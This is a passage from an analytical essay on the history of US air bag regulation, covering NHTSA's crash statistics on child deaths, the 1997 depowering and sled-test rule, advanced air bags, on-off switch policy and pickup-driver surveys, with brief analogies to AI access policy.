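One of NHTSA's two main sources of evidence was its Special Crash Investigations, in which teams examined individual crashes in detail. They used medical records and marks inside the car to decide whether contact with the air bag had caused the fatal injury. They counted a death as caused by the air bag only if they estimated that the crash had changed the car's speed by less than 25 mph, which meant the person would probably have survived without the bag.

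The other source is the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, a national census of fatal crashes that began in 1975. It records every death, including where the person sat and which part of the car took the impact. It doesn't record what caused the injuries, so a child killed by an air bag is recorded the same way as a child crushed by a truck.

Kahane compared deaths that investigators attributed to air bags with all deaths in frontal crashes at seats with air bags. The table shows this comparison for cars and light trucks from model years 1989 to 1997, using crashes from 1990 to 2003.

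| Occupants | Deaths attributed to the air bag | All frontal-crash deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 0-12 | 146 | 351 | 41.6% |
| – under 1 | 27 | 42 | 64.3% |
| – 1 to 5 | 80 | 158 | 50.6% |
| – 6 to 10 | 37 | 117 | 31.6% |
| – 11 to 12 | 2 | 34 | 5.9% |
| Passengers aged 13 and over | 9 | 3,899 | 0.23% |
| Drivers | 78 | 29,361 | 0.27% |

The shares are slightly inexact because some of the investigated crashes happened in parking lots and other private places that the census excludes. Even so, the difference between children and adults is very large. Among infants in rear-facing seats, investigators attributed 24 deaths to the air bag, and the census included only 25 deaths in frontal crashes.

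Belts and child seats helped, but the share was still 32% for children aged one to five who were in them, compared with 64% for unbelted children of the same age. Many of those belts and seats were used incorrectly, often with the shoulder strap under the child's arm. Both children aged 11 or 12 who were killed by air bags were wearing belts.

Some drivers were also at much higher risk than others. For women up to 5 feet 3 inches tall, the share was 1%, nearly four times the average for drivers. Among those who were also at least 70 and unbelted, it was 3.9% (7 deaths out of 180), about 14 times the average but still far below the figure for a six-year-old.

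### Why the totals looked good

In the table, air bags caused 233 of 33,611 deaths, or 0.7%. Children account for only 1% of all the deaths, so almost nothing that happened to them could have shown up in the overall figure. Looking at drivers separately in the census would have helped little, because preventing all 78 driver deaths from air bags would have lowered the total for drivers by about a quarter of one percent, too little to detect.

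The table leaves out any children the air bags saved, so a share of 41.6% does not by itself prove that children were worse off with air bags. Without air bags, the 146 children would presumably have lived and the other 205 would still have died. To break even, the bags would have to have saved 146 other children, which is 42% of the 351 who would then have died without them. That is hard to believe, because Kahane's 1996 estimate of the reduction in deaths for passengers aged 13 and over was 27%, and that was in purely frontal crashes, where air bags work best.

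Kahane had already tried to measure the net effect in 1996, when there were far fewer deaths to study. The method compares a front-seat passenger with the driver of the same car, because both were in the same crash. In cars with two air bags, 38 children aged 12 or under had died in the front passenger seat, along with 30 of the drivers beside them. In cars with an air bag only for the driver, the figures were 74 children and 110 drivers. The drivers had air bags in both cases, so the difference should come from the passenger bag:

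(38 ÷ 30) ÷ (74 ÷ 110) = 1.27 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 1.88

A child's risk of death was therefore about 88% higher with a passenger air bag. The same calculation for passengers of all ages gives a risk 12% lower:

(759 ÷ 721) ÷ (2,198 ÷ 1,843) = 1.05 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 0.88

The 38 children are included in the 759, but they make up only 5% of the total, so they hardly affect it. In Kahane's words, the good results for adults and teenagers "statistically eclipse" the bad ones for children. Anyone who looked only at the second calculation would have thought passenger air bags were working well.

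The size of the increase was very uncertain. Kahane preferred a comparison with cars that had no air bags, because it drew on 1,046 child deaths instead of 74. It gave an increase of 28%, which was not statistically significant, so chance could easily explain it. Both methods gave a much larger increase in head-on collisions with another vehicle (236% and 117%), where the driver is likely to have braked hard, which fits what investigators had seen. Kahane wrote that statistics this weak would not normally settle the matter, but the investigations had already established that air bags were killing children. In the 2006 report, Kahane described the same analysis as finding a significant increase, which is true of only some of the comparisons. Science Serving Society estimates the increase at 84% for unbelted children and 31% for belted ones.

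### Counts of deaths and lives saved

NHTSA updated its figures as more cars had air bags and it gathered data on more crashes. Investigators counted the deaths caused by air bags one by one, while the number of lives saved is a statistical estimate.

| As of | Estimated lives saved | Air bag deaths identified |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1995 | 1,136 | 30 |
| Mid-November 1996 | 1,664 | 51, including 31 children |
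| End of 2004 | 16,905 | |
| End of 2005 | | 264, including 166 children |
| 2010 report | 27,022 (to mid-2008) | More than 290 |

As of November 1996, air bags had saved about 33 people for each person they killed, but the ratio was much higher for drivers than for passengers. Air bags had saved 1,500 drivers and killed 19, a ratio of 79 to 1. They had saved 164 passengers and killed 32, a ratio of only 5 to 1. The passengers saved were teenagers and adults, while those killed were 31 children under ten and a 98-year-old woman.

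NHTSA had learned little from years of experience with driver air bags about how the bags affect children, because children don't drive. Passenger bags came later, and manufacturers had built about 2 million vehicles with them by the end of the 1993 model year. They built 25 million more over the next three model years. Investigators found that passenger bags killed one child in 1993, five in 1994, eight in 1995 and 17 in the first ten and a half months of 1996. By the time this pattern was clear, some 27 million vehicles had the bags.

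NHTSA also worked out what would happen if every car and light truck had the air bags of 1996 and nobody changed their behavior. Passenger bags would save 714 people aged 13 and over each year and kill 128 children, 38 of them infants in rear-facing seats. The net saving would be 586 lives a year. The agency described its problem as how to prevent the 128 deaths without losing the benefits of air bags.

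The projection never came true, because manufacturers made the bags less forceful and parents moved children to the back. But deaths continued for years because people kept driving the old cars. According to NHTSA, nearly 90% of the deaths it had attributed to air bags by 2010 were in vehicles built before 1998. It confirmed two deaths in 2007 and one in 2008, then stopped publishing regular counts.

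### How sure are the estimates of lives saved?

No one can identify the 27,022 people whom air bags saved. If an air bag saves the only person who would have died, the crash is not fatal and doesn't enter the census of fatal crashes. Since nearly 90% of fatal crashes involve a single death, the census omits many of the cases in which air bags worked. Levitt and Porter (1999), in *Sample Selection in the Estimation of Air Bag and Seat Belt Effectiveness*, argue that the usual methods of dealing with this omission overstate how effective air bags are.

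Analysts can estimate the benefit of air bags by comparing deaths in frontal crashes, where air bags help, with deaths in other crashes, where they mostly don't. If cars with air bags have relatively few frontal deaths, analysts attribute the difference to the air bags. But Levitt and Porter found that people who drove cars with air bags were already more careful. In fatal two-vehicle crashes, for example, police were 19% less likely to report that they had been drinking. Careful drivers are hit by other drivers more often than they hit someone else, so they would have fewer frontal crashes even without an air bag.

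Levitt and Porter instead used only crashes in which someone in another vehicle died. Those crashes are in the census whether or not the air bag saved the person being studied. They estimated that air bags reduce deaths by 16% in direct frontal crashes and by about 9% overall. Kahane estimated that air bags reduce drivers' deaths by about 30% in purely frontal crashes and 11% overall.

The overall estimates of 11% and 9% are closer than they may seem, because both fall within Kahane's margin of error of 7% to 15%. Kahane also averaged the frontal comparison with the one between drivers and passengers, which is less open to Levitt and Porter's objection because both people are in the same car. Using 9% instead of 11% would still lower the estimate of lives saved by the end of 2004 from 16,905 to roughly 13,500. The lower figure is about 50 times the number of deaths NHTSA had attributed to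 air bags a year later, so air bags did more good than harm overall by either estimate.

Both estimates are well below what NHTSA had forecast. In 1984 it predicted that air bags in every car would save between 3,780 and 8,630 people a year if nobody wore a lap belt. In 1996 it estimated that air bags in every car and light truck would save just over 3,000 a year. The estimate fell partly because more people were wearing belts, which left fewer deaths for air bags to prevent.

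### What both kinds of records can miss

The investigators' count of deaths is probably too low. It left out people who would have survived a crash above 25 mph if the air bag had not killed them. NHTSA reviewed every front-seat child death in the census and sent a team whenever the crash looked mild enough. It did no such review for adults, so investigators are more likely to have missed deaths among drivers. This may explain some of the gap between children and adults in the table, but investigators would have to have missed thousands of drivers to explain all of it.

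The census, by contrast, covers nearly everyone who died, but it can only show the difference between lives saved and lives lost. Kahane's 1996 report found that air bags had little or no net effect on drivers aged 70 or over, and offered three possible explanations. The bags might have done nothing for these drivers, injured only those who would have died anyway, or killed some and saved an equal number of others. Kahane thought the first explanation was the least likely, but the census could not show which was right.

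The differences among the three matter to an engineer, but not to a 75-year-old deciding whether to buy a car with an air bag. If the bags were killing some older drivers and saving others, a gentler design could avoid those deaths and still save the others. Finding out whether this was happening would have required investigating the crashes one at a time.

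## Depowering: what was predicted and what happened

By 1995, engineers could quickly make air bags less dangerous to children by depowering them, which means removing some of the propellant or stored gas so that the bags open less forcefully. But many cars with weaker bags would have failed a federal crash test, so NHTSA had to change the test first, which it did in March 1997. It expected that weaker bags would save children but that some adults would die whom the stronger bags would have saved.

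### The test that blocked weaker air bags

Federal rules left the design of air bags to manufacturers but required cars to pass the 30 mph barrier test with unbelted dummies, both head-on and at angles of up to 30 degrees. The dummy's chest deceleration could not exceed 60 g, or 60 times the acceleration of gravity. With less gas in the bag, an unbelted body is more likely to push through it and hit the steering wheel or dashboard, which raises chest deceleration.

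Kahane recounts that in 1995 an engineer from Ford recommended lowering the test speed to 25 mph, because the company doubted that gentler bags could pass at 30 mph. NHTSA suggested raising the chest limit to 80 g instead. In August 1996, the American Automobile Manufacturers Association (AAMA), a trade group, asked for a test in which the vehicle would sit on a sled that slowed from 30 mph along a fixed deceleration curve, the same for every model. The vehicle would not hit anything, so its front would not crumple.

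According to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (1997), the resulting rule, a vehicle could meet the existing injury limits in AAMA's first version of the test without any air bag. AAMA then proposed a harder version, in which the sled stopped in 125 milliseconds instead of 143, and added limits on the forces on the neck. The neck limits mattered because, even in the harder version, one vehicle met all the old limits without an air bag, though it only just met the chest limit for the passenger. The harder version still stopped the sled about as gradually as a barrier crash stopped a large car of the 1970s, and less abruptly than one stopped a typical car of the 1990s.

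From March 19, 1997, manufacturers could choose either test. NHTSA admitted that the sled test was the poorer measure of safety because it left out angled crashes and the collapse of the car's structure. The agency accepted it because manufacturers could run many more sled tests in the same time and would not have to adapt the bag to each model's crash behavior.

Most of the roughly 160 comments on the proposal supported depowering, including those from carmakers, the National Transportation Safety Board and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund. The consumer group Public Citizen supported it only with a time limit. The Center for Auto Safety and the Parents' Coalition for Air Bag Warnings opposed it, predicting a substantial increase in adult deaths. The Coalition argued that air bags were opening in crashes too mild to need them, and that raising the speed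 that triggers the bag and adding off switches would protect children without making adults less safe. The Center suggested dual-stage inflators, which fill the bag gently in a mild crash and forcefully in a severe one.

NHTSA replied that the existing rules already allowed higher trigger speeds and dual-stage inflators, and that depowering could be done faster in many vehicles. This answered the objection to the rule, but it left manufacturers open to criticism for not having put dual-stage inflators into production. Several of them had reported good results with dual-stage designs in the 1970s, and NHTSA's 1984 analysis had listed such inflators among the ways to protect people too close to the bag. The choice in 1997 between protecting children and protecting unbelted adults was so stark partly because these designs were not in production. NHTSA set the sled test to expire in September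 2001 to push manufacturers toward better designs, but later extended it to September 2006.

### The forecast

NHTSA based its forecast on 89 laboratory tests from April to August 1996. Technicians fired air bags at full strength or depowered by 18% to 60%, using dummies sized from a one-year-old to an average man. When they placed child dummies against the dashboard, weaker bags put much less force on the neck. The agency converted those forces into probabilities of death and estimated that depowering by 20% to 35% would prevent 44% of air bag deaths among children aged 1 to 12. It made no estimate for infants in rear-facing seats, because it had tested those seats only with full-strength bags.

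NHTSA forecast that depowering would increase deaths among unbelted adults sitting normally by 16% for front passengers and by less than 1% for drivers. It thought the difference was due to the steering column, which absorbs energy when a driver hits it. The agency expected little change for belted adults, between 2% fewer deaths and 3% more.

NHTSA also converted the percentages into numbers of lives, apparently over the lifetime of one model year's vehicles. Depowering would save 47 children, up to 32 adults too close to the bag, and 4 to 22 belted passengers, or about 100 people at most. But depowered air bags would save 34 to 280 fewer teenage and adult passengers and 16 to 151 fewer drivers, a loss of 50 to 431 lives. The rule's net effect could therefore range from a few dozen lives saved to more than 300 lost.

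The range was so wide mainly because nobody knew what share of fatal frontal crashes resemble a crash into a barrier, where a strong bag helps most. NHTSA assumed between 34% and 100%, while AAMA argued for about 10%. AAMA also claimed that weaker bags would save 215 to 330 small, unbelted drivers. NHTSA rejected that figure because its investigators had found far fewer drivers killed by air bags.

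### Shifting risk to people who could buckle up

NHTSA wrote that it would accept depowering even if it led to more deaths overall. It gave more weight to quickly stopping air bags from killing people than to its own estimates of lives saved and lost. The agency objected especially to deaths in low-speed crashes that left everyone else in the car unhurt. It contrasted these with the cracked ribs a seat belt can cause in a severe crash, where the belt probably prevents a worse injury.

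In Richens and colleagues' harm formula, NHTSA was penalizing deaths caused by the device. Under its most pessimistic forecast, the rule would make sense only if a death caused by an air bag counted more than five times as much as a death the bag failed to prevent. NHTSA never stated such a weight, and under its most optimistic forecast the rule would make sense without one.

The agency's other main reason was that unbelted teenagers and adults could protect themselves by wearing a belt, as 49 states required, whereas small children depend on other people. The oldest of the 38 children whom air bags had killed by then was nine. The unbelted adult resembles the resident in Scanlon's case who climbed over the barriers despite a warning.

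The argument fits most of the people at risk, but not all. NHTSA forecast up to 2.7% more deaths among belted drivers, who were already doing what the agency asked. The agency also knew that about half the people in potentially fatal crashes did not wear belts, and that most of the people air bags saved were unbelted. It planned campaigns and stricter enforcement to increase belt use, but weaker bags would reach the road whether or not the campaigns worked.

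NHTSA also argued that deaths among children could turn the public against air bags and so lead to more deaths in the long run. If so, even someone who cares only about the total number of deaths could support the rule. The agency did not try to estimate how likely this was.

### What happened to children

About 70% of vehicles sold in the 1998 model year were sled-certified from the start of that year, and about 99% were by the start of the next. Sled certification allowed a weaker bag but did not require one. Among 1998 vehicles for which NHTSA had detailed data, manufacturers had depowered 84% of driver bags and 70% of passenger bags. Peak pressure fell by an average of 13% on each side and built up more slowly. Passenger bags had also been getting smaller since 1993, and by 1998 they stopped an average of nine inches farther from the passenger. Kahane's evaluation therefore measures the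 effect of the whole redesign and cannot isolate the effect of removing gas.

Kahane began with the deaths of children aged 12 and under that investigators had attributed to air bags. The table shows the number of these deaths divided by vehicle-years (one vehicle-year is one vehicle registered for one year).

| Years of crashes | Type of air bag | Children killed by the bag | Vehicle-years (millions) | Deaths per billion vehicle-years |
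|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1997 | First-generation | 65 | 73 | 887 |
| 1998–2003 | First-generation | 75 | 213 | 353 |
| 1998–2003 | Sled-certified | 15 | 244 | 62 |

In the same years, the death rate was 83% lower with sled-certified bags than with first-generation bags, nearly twice the reduction NHTSA had forecast. The rate for first-generation bags had also fallen by 60% since 1990–1997, which Kahane attributes to changes in behavior, mainly parents moving children to the back seat. Together, the changes in behavior and the redesign reduced the death rate by 93%, to about 7% of its 1990–1997 level (0.40 × 0.17).

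The separation is imperfect because a death rate per vehicle also falls when fewer children ride in front, and owners of newer cars may have been more careful about this than owners of older ones. Some of the 83% could therefore be due to where parents seated their children rather than to changes in air bag design.

Kahane's other method, double-pair comparison, avoids this problem. This is the 1996 comparison of children with the drivers beside them, and it uses only crashes in which the child, the driver or both died. If parents move a child to the back, that car drops out of both counts, so the ratio of child deaths to driver deaths stays roughly the same. In frontal crashes, 348 children and 261 drivers died in cars with first-generation passenger bags, compared with 132 children and 179 drivers in cars with sled-certified bags:

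(132 ÷ 179) ÷ (348 ÷ 261) = 0.737 ÷ 1.333 ≈ 0.55

A child's risk of dying in a frontal crash was 45% lower after the redesign (90% confidence interval 30% to 56%). That figure covers all deaths in frontal crashes, including those the air bag did not cause, so it is smaller than the 83%. Kahane also measured the same deaths per vehicle-year and found a 55% reduction. If the whole gap between 45% and 55% came from where children sat, the same correction would lower the 83% to roughly 79%.

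The larger set of crashes also allowed a firmer estimate of the effect of first-generation bags. They had raised children's risk in frontal crashes by 47%, with a margin of error from 17% to 85%, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the increase. The number of child deaths per driver death shows that the effect varied greatly with age.

| Age of child | No passenger bag | First-generation | Sled-certified |
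|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.98 | 2.25 | 0.94 |
| 6–10 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 11–12 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

For children up to ten, the redesign removed the added danger but gave little or no protection compared with having no bag. Children aged 11 and 12 had benefited from the original bags and continued to benefit from the new ones. Unbelted children aged one to five may still have been worse off than with no bag (1.75 against 1.23), but only 28 such children died in cars with the new bags, which is too few to be sure.

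There were too few infant deaths to use this method. Infant deaths per vehicle-year in frontal crashes fell by 59%. Investigators found 11 infants in rear-facing seats killed by first-generation bags and none killed by sled-certified bags in the same years.

### What happened to adults

Kahane could not use double-pair comparison for adults because manufacturers usually changed the driver's and passenger's bags at the same time, which left no unchanged seat for comparison. In the analysis of children, the driver's bag had also changed, but any effect on drivers was negligible compared with the effect on children.

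For adults, Kahane compared frontal deaths with deaths in other crashes, such as side impacts and rollovers. The comparison covered up to three model years before and after sled certification, and excluded vehicles that had gained other safety features, such as side air bags, during that period. Among drivers, there were 1.293 frontal deaths for each non-frontal death before the change and 1.291 after it. Drivers' risk of dying in frontal crashes was therefore practically the same, with a margin of error from 5% lower to 4% higher.

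| Adults and teenagers | Forecast change in deaths | Measured change in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unbelted drivers | +0.04% to +0.6% | +5% |
| Belted drivers | +0.3% to +2.7% | −5% |
| Unbelted passengers | +1.9% to +15.6% | −7% |
| Belted passengers | −1.6% to −0.3% | −5% |

None of the measured changes is statistically significant. For unbelted passengers, the death counts imply a margin of error from about a 19% decrease to a 7% increase, which excludes the worst of NHTSA's forecasts. For drivers as a whole, the margin is wider than the forecast changes, so an increase of 1% or 2% could have occurred without showing up in the data.

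These small percentages matter because so many drivers die in frontal crashes. If the true effect was a 4% increase, it would account for about 290 of the 7,629 deaths of drivers with sled-certified bags in Kahane's sample. The redesign prevented roughly 70 child deaths from air bags through 2003. Kahane concludes that the new bags preserved the benefits for adults, and the best estimate supports this. But the data are also consistent with the redesign having caused more deaths than it prevented, or having saved several hundred drivers as well as the children.

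There are also signs that some unbelted drivers lost protection. The change in risk differed significantly between unbelted and belted drivers, although neither group's change was statistically significant by itself. In head-on impacts, unbelted drivers' risk rose significantly, by 10% overall and by 22% in passenger cars. Engineers had expected weaker bags to fail in these crashes, where the car stops abruptly and no belt absorbs part of the force.

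Unbelted drivers up to 5 feet 3 inches tall, who were among the people the redesign was supposed to help, had a 33% higher risk in head-on impacts. The old bags had caused only about 1% of frontal deaths among women of that height, so preventing those deaths could not offset an increase anywhere near that large.

Kahane tested dozens of overlapping groups, so some would look worse by chance. The increase for short drivers was smaller, and no longer significant, in models that NHTSA knew to be depowered. But the increase for unbelted drivers of passenger cars was larger in those models (30% instead of 22%), which makes chance a less likely explanation. Kahane notes that first-generation bags had cut unbelted drivers' risk in head-on impacts by 34%. Even after a 22% increase, their risk would be about 20% lower than with no air bag. These drivers were probably worse off than with the old bag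 and better off than with none, so whether the redesign harmed them depends on which of those is the default, as it did for the virologist using Fable.

### Other studies and advanced air bags

Kahane worked for NHTSA and was evaluating NHTSA's own rule, so studies by others are a useful check. *Driver Mortality in Frontal Crashes* (2005), by Braver, Kyrychenko and Ferguson, compared deaths per registered vehicle in 2000–2002. Drivers' death rate was 6% lower with redesigned bags, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate for drivers of pickup trucks was significantly higher with redesigned bags, but Kahane found no such increase with more data and a different method.

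Researchers from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the insurer State Farm studied belted children aged 3 to 15 in the front seat. In passenger cars, redesigned bags cut the odds of at least a moderate injury by 51%. In SUVs the odds were 30% higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kahane therefore checked SUVs separately and found that children's risk of death in frontal crashes had fallen by 48%, which suggests that the higher odds of injury were due to chance.

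In May 2000, NHTSA adopted the permanent rule on advanced air bags, which would replace the sled test. NHTSA also added tests with dummies representing small women and children aged one, three and six. Most manufacturers chose to use seat sensors that switch the passenger bag off for a child. The rule also allowed a system that tracks the person's movement and switches the bag off if they come too close, but no manufacturer had used that option by 2013.

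The rule brought back the barrier test with unbelted dummies, but at 20 to 25 mph. In 1997, NHTSA had seen no reason to assume that it would drop the 30 mph test. Ford had wanted the new top speed of 25 mph in 1995. A measure that NHTSA introduced as temporary led to a permanently lower test speed for unbelted adults, although better designs could now make up for some of the difference.

The most worrying result about advanced air bags came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. In *How Have Changes in Air Bag Designs Affected Frontal Crash Mortality?* (2010), Braver, Shardell and Teoh compared advanced bags with sled-certified bags that already had some advanced features, such as dual-stage inflators. After adjusting for vehicle age, they found that drivers with the advanced bags had a 13% higher death rate in frontal crashes. The increase was larger for drivers who wore seat belts,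 as NHTSA had been urging everyone to do.

Greenwell (2013), in *Evaluation of the Certified-Advanced Air Bags*, repeated the comparison for NHTSA with 2,573 front-seat deaths in vehicles with advanced bags, four times as many as the Institute had. Side air bags were becoming more common at the same time and reducing deaths in side impacts, so Greenwell replaced Kahane's comparison group with pedestrians and cyclists killed by the same models, whom a car's air bags do not affect. With advanced bags, the risk of death was 4% lower for drivers and 2% higher for front passengers, but neither difference was statistically significant.

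When Greenwell used the same kind of older bags as the Institute, drivers' risk was 7% lower. The counts imply a margin of error from about 17% lower to 5% higher, which is hard to reconcile with a 13% increase. The result is less clear for belted drivers, for whom Greenwell found a 6% increase that was not significant. The published test statistic implies a range from about 6% lower to 19% higher. Greenwell concludes that the newer data do not support the Institute's finding, but the data do not rule out a real increase for belted drivers.

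Advanced bags brought children little detectable benefit over sled-certified ones. Fifteen children died in frontal crashes in the front seats of sled-certified vehicles and 12 in those with advanced bags, or 218 and 207 per billion vehicle-years. The rate for first-generation bags in 1998–2004 had been 992. Little room for improvement remained when advanced bags arrived, because manufacturers had already made the bags gentler and parents had moved most young children to the back. Between 2004 and 2011, investigators found no child killed by an advanced bag in the model years studied, though Greenwell notes that people may also have become less likely to report such crashes.

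### Cars already on the road

None of these improvements reached the millions of cars that already had first-generation bags. Kahane counted 90 children killed by air bags between 1998 and 2003, and 75 of them were in those older cars. If the older bags had been as safe for children as the sled-certified ones, they would have killed about 13 children instead of 75. In an older car, a child's safety from the air bag depended on where the child sat and, if the car had a switch, on whether someone turned the bag off.

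## Warnings, off switches and the back seat: surveys of what people did

NHTSA could not redesign the air bags in cars that people already owned. Instead, it urged parents to put children in the back seat, and it let some owners fit an off switch.

### Who could have a switch

US law bars dealers and repair shops from disabling safety equipment that federal rules require, but owners may do it themselves. From October 1996 to October 1997, NHTSA received 11,838 letters asking it to let a shop disconnect an air bag, and about 60% of them concerned short adults. It approved requests case by case, mostly for adults with medical conditions. In January 1997 it proposed letting any owner have a shop disconnect a bag after the owner read a brochure.

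The final rule, NHTSA's *Air Bag On-Off Switches* (1997), was much stricter. It allowed a switch instead of disconnection, and only for vehicles used by someone in one of four groups:

- infants in rear-facing seats who had to ride in front
- people whose doctors judged that a medical condition made the air bag more dangerous than going without it
- children aged 1 to 12 who had to ride in front
- drivers who could not keep their breastbone 10 inches from the air bag cover

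NHTSA thought that people in the first two groups would definitely be safer with the bag off, and that the others might be. It arrived at 10 inches by adding the two or three inches where the bag is most dangerous, five inches for the driver's forward movement while the bag inflates, and a margin of two or three inches.

Owners had to certify on a form that they had read the brochure and that they or another user of the vehicle belonged to a risk group, with a separate certification for each seat. They did not have to send proof. NHTSA had considered requiring it, but questioned whether that would mean asking large families for birth certificates and short drivers for photographs of themselves with a ruler.

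If NHTSA approved the request, it sent a letter that the owner could take to a dealer or repair shop. The shop could refuse the job or ask the owner to waive liability. NHTSA put the cost at $38 to $63 for one seat.

The switch needed a key and had to be separate from the ignition, so that starting the car could not turn the bag off. Once off, the bag stayed off until someone turned it back on, and a yellow warning light stayed lit the whole time.

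### Why NHTSA did not let everyone disconnect

Almost all of the roughly 600 members of the public who commented on the January proposal wanted owners to be free to choose whether to disconnect their air bags. The National Transportation Safety Board and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety agreed, but most of the companies and other organizations that commented did not. General Motors predicted that safety-conscious people would be the ones to disconnect their air bags, although they already wore seat belts and so had little to fear from the bags.

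NHTSA's estimates gave reason for caution about off switches, especially for drivers. If every driver at risk from the bag used a switch, 45 fewer drivers would die between 1998 and 2001. But for every 1% of other drivers who kept the bag off, 42 more would die, so misuse by just over 1% of them would cancel the benefit. Switches for the passenger's bag could save up to 177 children, but for every 1% of teenagers and adults who rode with the bag off, nine more would die. Misuse would have to reach about 20% to cancel that benefit.

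Far more than 1% of drivers seemed to want a switch. In an August 1997 survey by the Insurance Institute, 27% of vehicle owners wanted one for the driver's bag. The figure fell to 12% after interviewers told owners about the cost, the benefits of air bags and other ways to reduce the risk. Few people needed one, though. Another Institute survey found that only 5% of female drivers normally sat within 10 inches of the bag. Of 13 women 4 feet 8 inches to 5 feet 2 inches tall, ten could sit at least that far back in all 12 vehicles tested, and the others could in most. NHTSA also had a panel of physicians from 17 medical organizations review conditions such as asthma, osteoporosis and having a pacemaker. The panel concluded that a medical condition justified disconnection only if it stopped someone from keeping a safe distance.

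A disconnected air bag also fails to protect later passengers and owners, who may not know about it. An adult who accepts that risk cannot accept it for them. With a switch, the driver can turn the bag back on for the next passenger. Disconnecting the bag was more dangerous in cars with some newer seat belts, which let out extra webbing in a severe crash and relied on the bag to catch the person.

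NHTSA admitted that even its restricted rule might cause more deaths than it prevented. It argued, as it had for depowering, that air bags could lose public support if they killed children. It also worried that owners who could not get a switch would disconnect the bag illegally or injure themselves trying.

### Few owners applied

NHTSA expected at least 100,000 request forms for air bag on-off switches in the first year and an average of at least 80,000 a year over three years. *Results of the Survey on the Use of Passenger Air Bag On-Off Switches* (Morgan, 2003), a report for NHTSA, shows that by August 2002, nearly five years later, the agency had authorized 91,482 switches and knew of only 12,513 that shops had installed. The comparison with the forecast is rough, because one form could cover two switches and the total excludes rejected requests, but the number authorized was far below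 the 240,000 forms expected in the first three years alone.

The surveys had been an even worse guide to how many switches would be installed. In August 1997, 16% of owners still wanted a switch for the passenger's bag after hearing the facts. Manufacturers had installed more than 20 million passenger bags by then, so 16% would have meant over three million switches. Saying yes to an interviewer was easy, but getting a switch meant filling in a form, finding a willing shop and paying for the work, and owners could move a child to the back seat for free. Some shops may also have failed to report installations, so 12,513 is probably too low.

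### How pickup drivers used their switches

More than 97% of air bag off switches were in pickup trucks, whose owners had not applied for them. Since 1995, NHTSA had let manufacturers fit a switch for the passenger air bag in new vehicles with no back seat or a back seat too small for a rear-facing child seat. By July 2001, 11.7 million pickups had a switch.

From July to November 2000, surveyors interviewed 3,182 pickup drivers in California, Georgia, Michigan and Texas and recorded how the air bag switch was set. They had to approach stopped vehicles because nobody can see the setting from a distance. In 617 of the trucks, at least one front passenger was 12 or younger. The four states were not a representative sample of the country.

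| Front passenger | Correct setting | Bags actually on |
|---|---|---|
| Infant or rear-facing seat | Off | 14% |
| Age 1–2 | Off | 27% |
| 3–4 | Off | 24% |
| 5–6 | Off | 26% |
| 7–8 | Off | 41% |
| 9–10 | Off | 53% |
| 11–12 | Off | 70% |
| 13–15 | On | 78% |
| 16–19 | On | 83% |
| 20–59 | On | 85% |
| 60–69 | On | 81% |
| 70 and over | On | 44% |

Drivers had left the bag on in 48% of the trucks whose only front passengers were children aged 1 to 12. They had turned it off in 17% of those carrying only older passengers. They did best with infants and rear-facing seats, turning the bag off 86% of the time, although this figure comes from fewer than 30 trucks. In the four trucks where the bag was on, two drivers had borrowed the truck and two thought they had turned the bag off.

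Nearly all the drivers (98%) knew they had a switch, and 97% knew how it was set. But many did not know which children counted as small. Some thought a three-year-old was safe in front of an air bag, and others worried about teenagers over six feet tall. NHTSA was partly to blame, because its only brochure about switches was for people deciding whether to get one, and it had no plain instruction to turn the bag off for children aged 1 to 12.

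Some drivers always left the bag off because they feared forgetting to turn it off for a child. Others had heard that air bags were dangerous for short, elderly drivers and turned the bag off for elderly passengers, even though passengers can sit much farther back. When a child sat in the middle and an adult sat by the door, no setting was right for both. The bag was on in 65% of those trucks.

Some of these mistakes were much less dangerous than others. Kahane's later figures suggest that even first-generation bags protected children aged 11 and 12, so the 70% of drivers who left the bag on for them may have been right to ignore the official advice. The 1998 redesign had also removed most of the added danger to younger children in newer trucks. The most dangerous mistake, leaving the bag on for an infant, was also the least common.

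Morgan estimates that by the end of 2001, 17 teenagers and adults had died in these pickups because the bag was off, while the bags had saved 81. NHTSA had no estimate of how many children the switches had saved, so the net effect of the switches is unknown.

The survey suggests that putting a switch in every vehicle would have caused more deaths than it prevented. With the passenger's bag off for 17% of teenagers and adults, NHTSA's 1997 estimates imply about 153 extra deaths over four years (17 percentage points × 9 deaths per point). Turning the bag off for 86% of all children, the rate for infants, would have saved about 152 lives (0.86 × 177), and drivers made more errors with older children than with infants. Car owners might have been more careful than pickup drivers, but NHTSA had good reason to refuse in 1997 to let manufacturers fit switches in all new vehicles.

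NHTSA's form could limit who got a switch but not how they used it afterward. Companies that approve users for access to an AI model have the same problem. Drivers used the switch best when it was obvious who was at risk, as with a baby in a rear-facing seat. They did much worse when the rule depended on a child's exact age and they had to remember it on every trip. Better instructions could have corrected the misunderstandings about age, but drivers would still have forgotten. Morgan therefore regarded switches as a fairly successful stopgap until automatic systems could replace them.

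### Moving children to the back seat

Moving a child to the back does not take protection away from anyone else, and it also helps in cars without air bags. NHTSA found that in crashes from 1988 to 1994, when few cars had a passenger air bag, sitting in the back reduced a child's risk of death by 27%.

The first warnings were mostly about infants. NHTSA required warning labels on sun visors under a 1993 rule and on rear-facing child seats from August 1994. After more children died, it ordered more prominent labels in November 1996, including a temporary one on the dashboard of new vehicles. Manufacturers sent copies to nearly everyone who already owned a vehicle with a passenger air bag.

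In January 1996, NHTSA and two partners brought together more than 180 safety professionals. Carmakers, insurers and other members of the resulting coalition pledged almost $10 million for public education, stronger seat belt laws and stricter enforcement. According to NHTSA, 78% of parents surveyed in 1996 thought it was safe for children aged eight or under to ride in front of a passenger air bag. By 2002, only 18% did. The share who said they carried infants in front fell from 16% to 1% in four years.

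Crash records show how much of this change occurred in practice. NHTSA analyzed where 363,579 children had been sitting in crashes in Florida, Maryland and Utah.

| Age | In front, 1995 | In front, 2001 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 26% | 8% | −69% |
| 4–7 | 33% | 19% | −42% |
| 8–12 | 39% | 35% | −10% |

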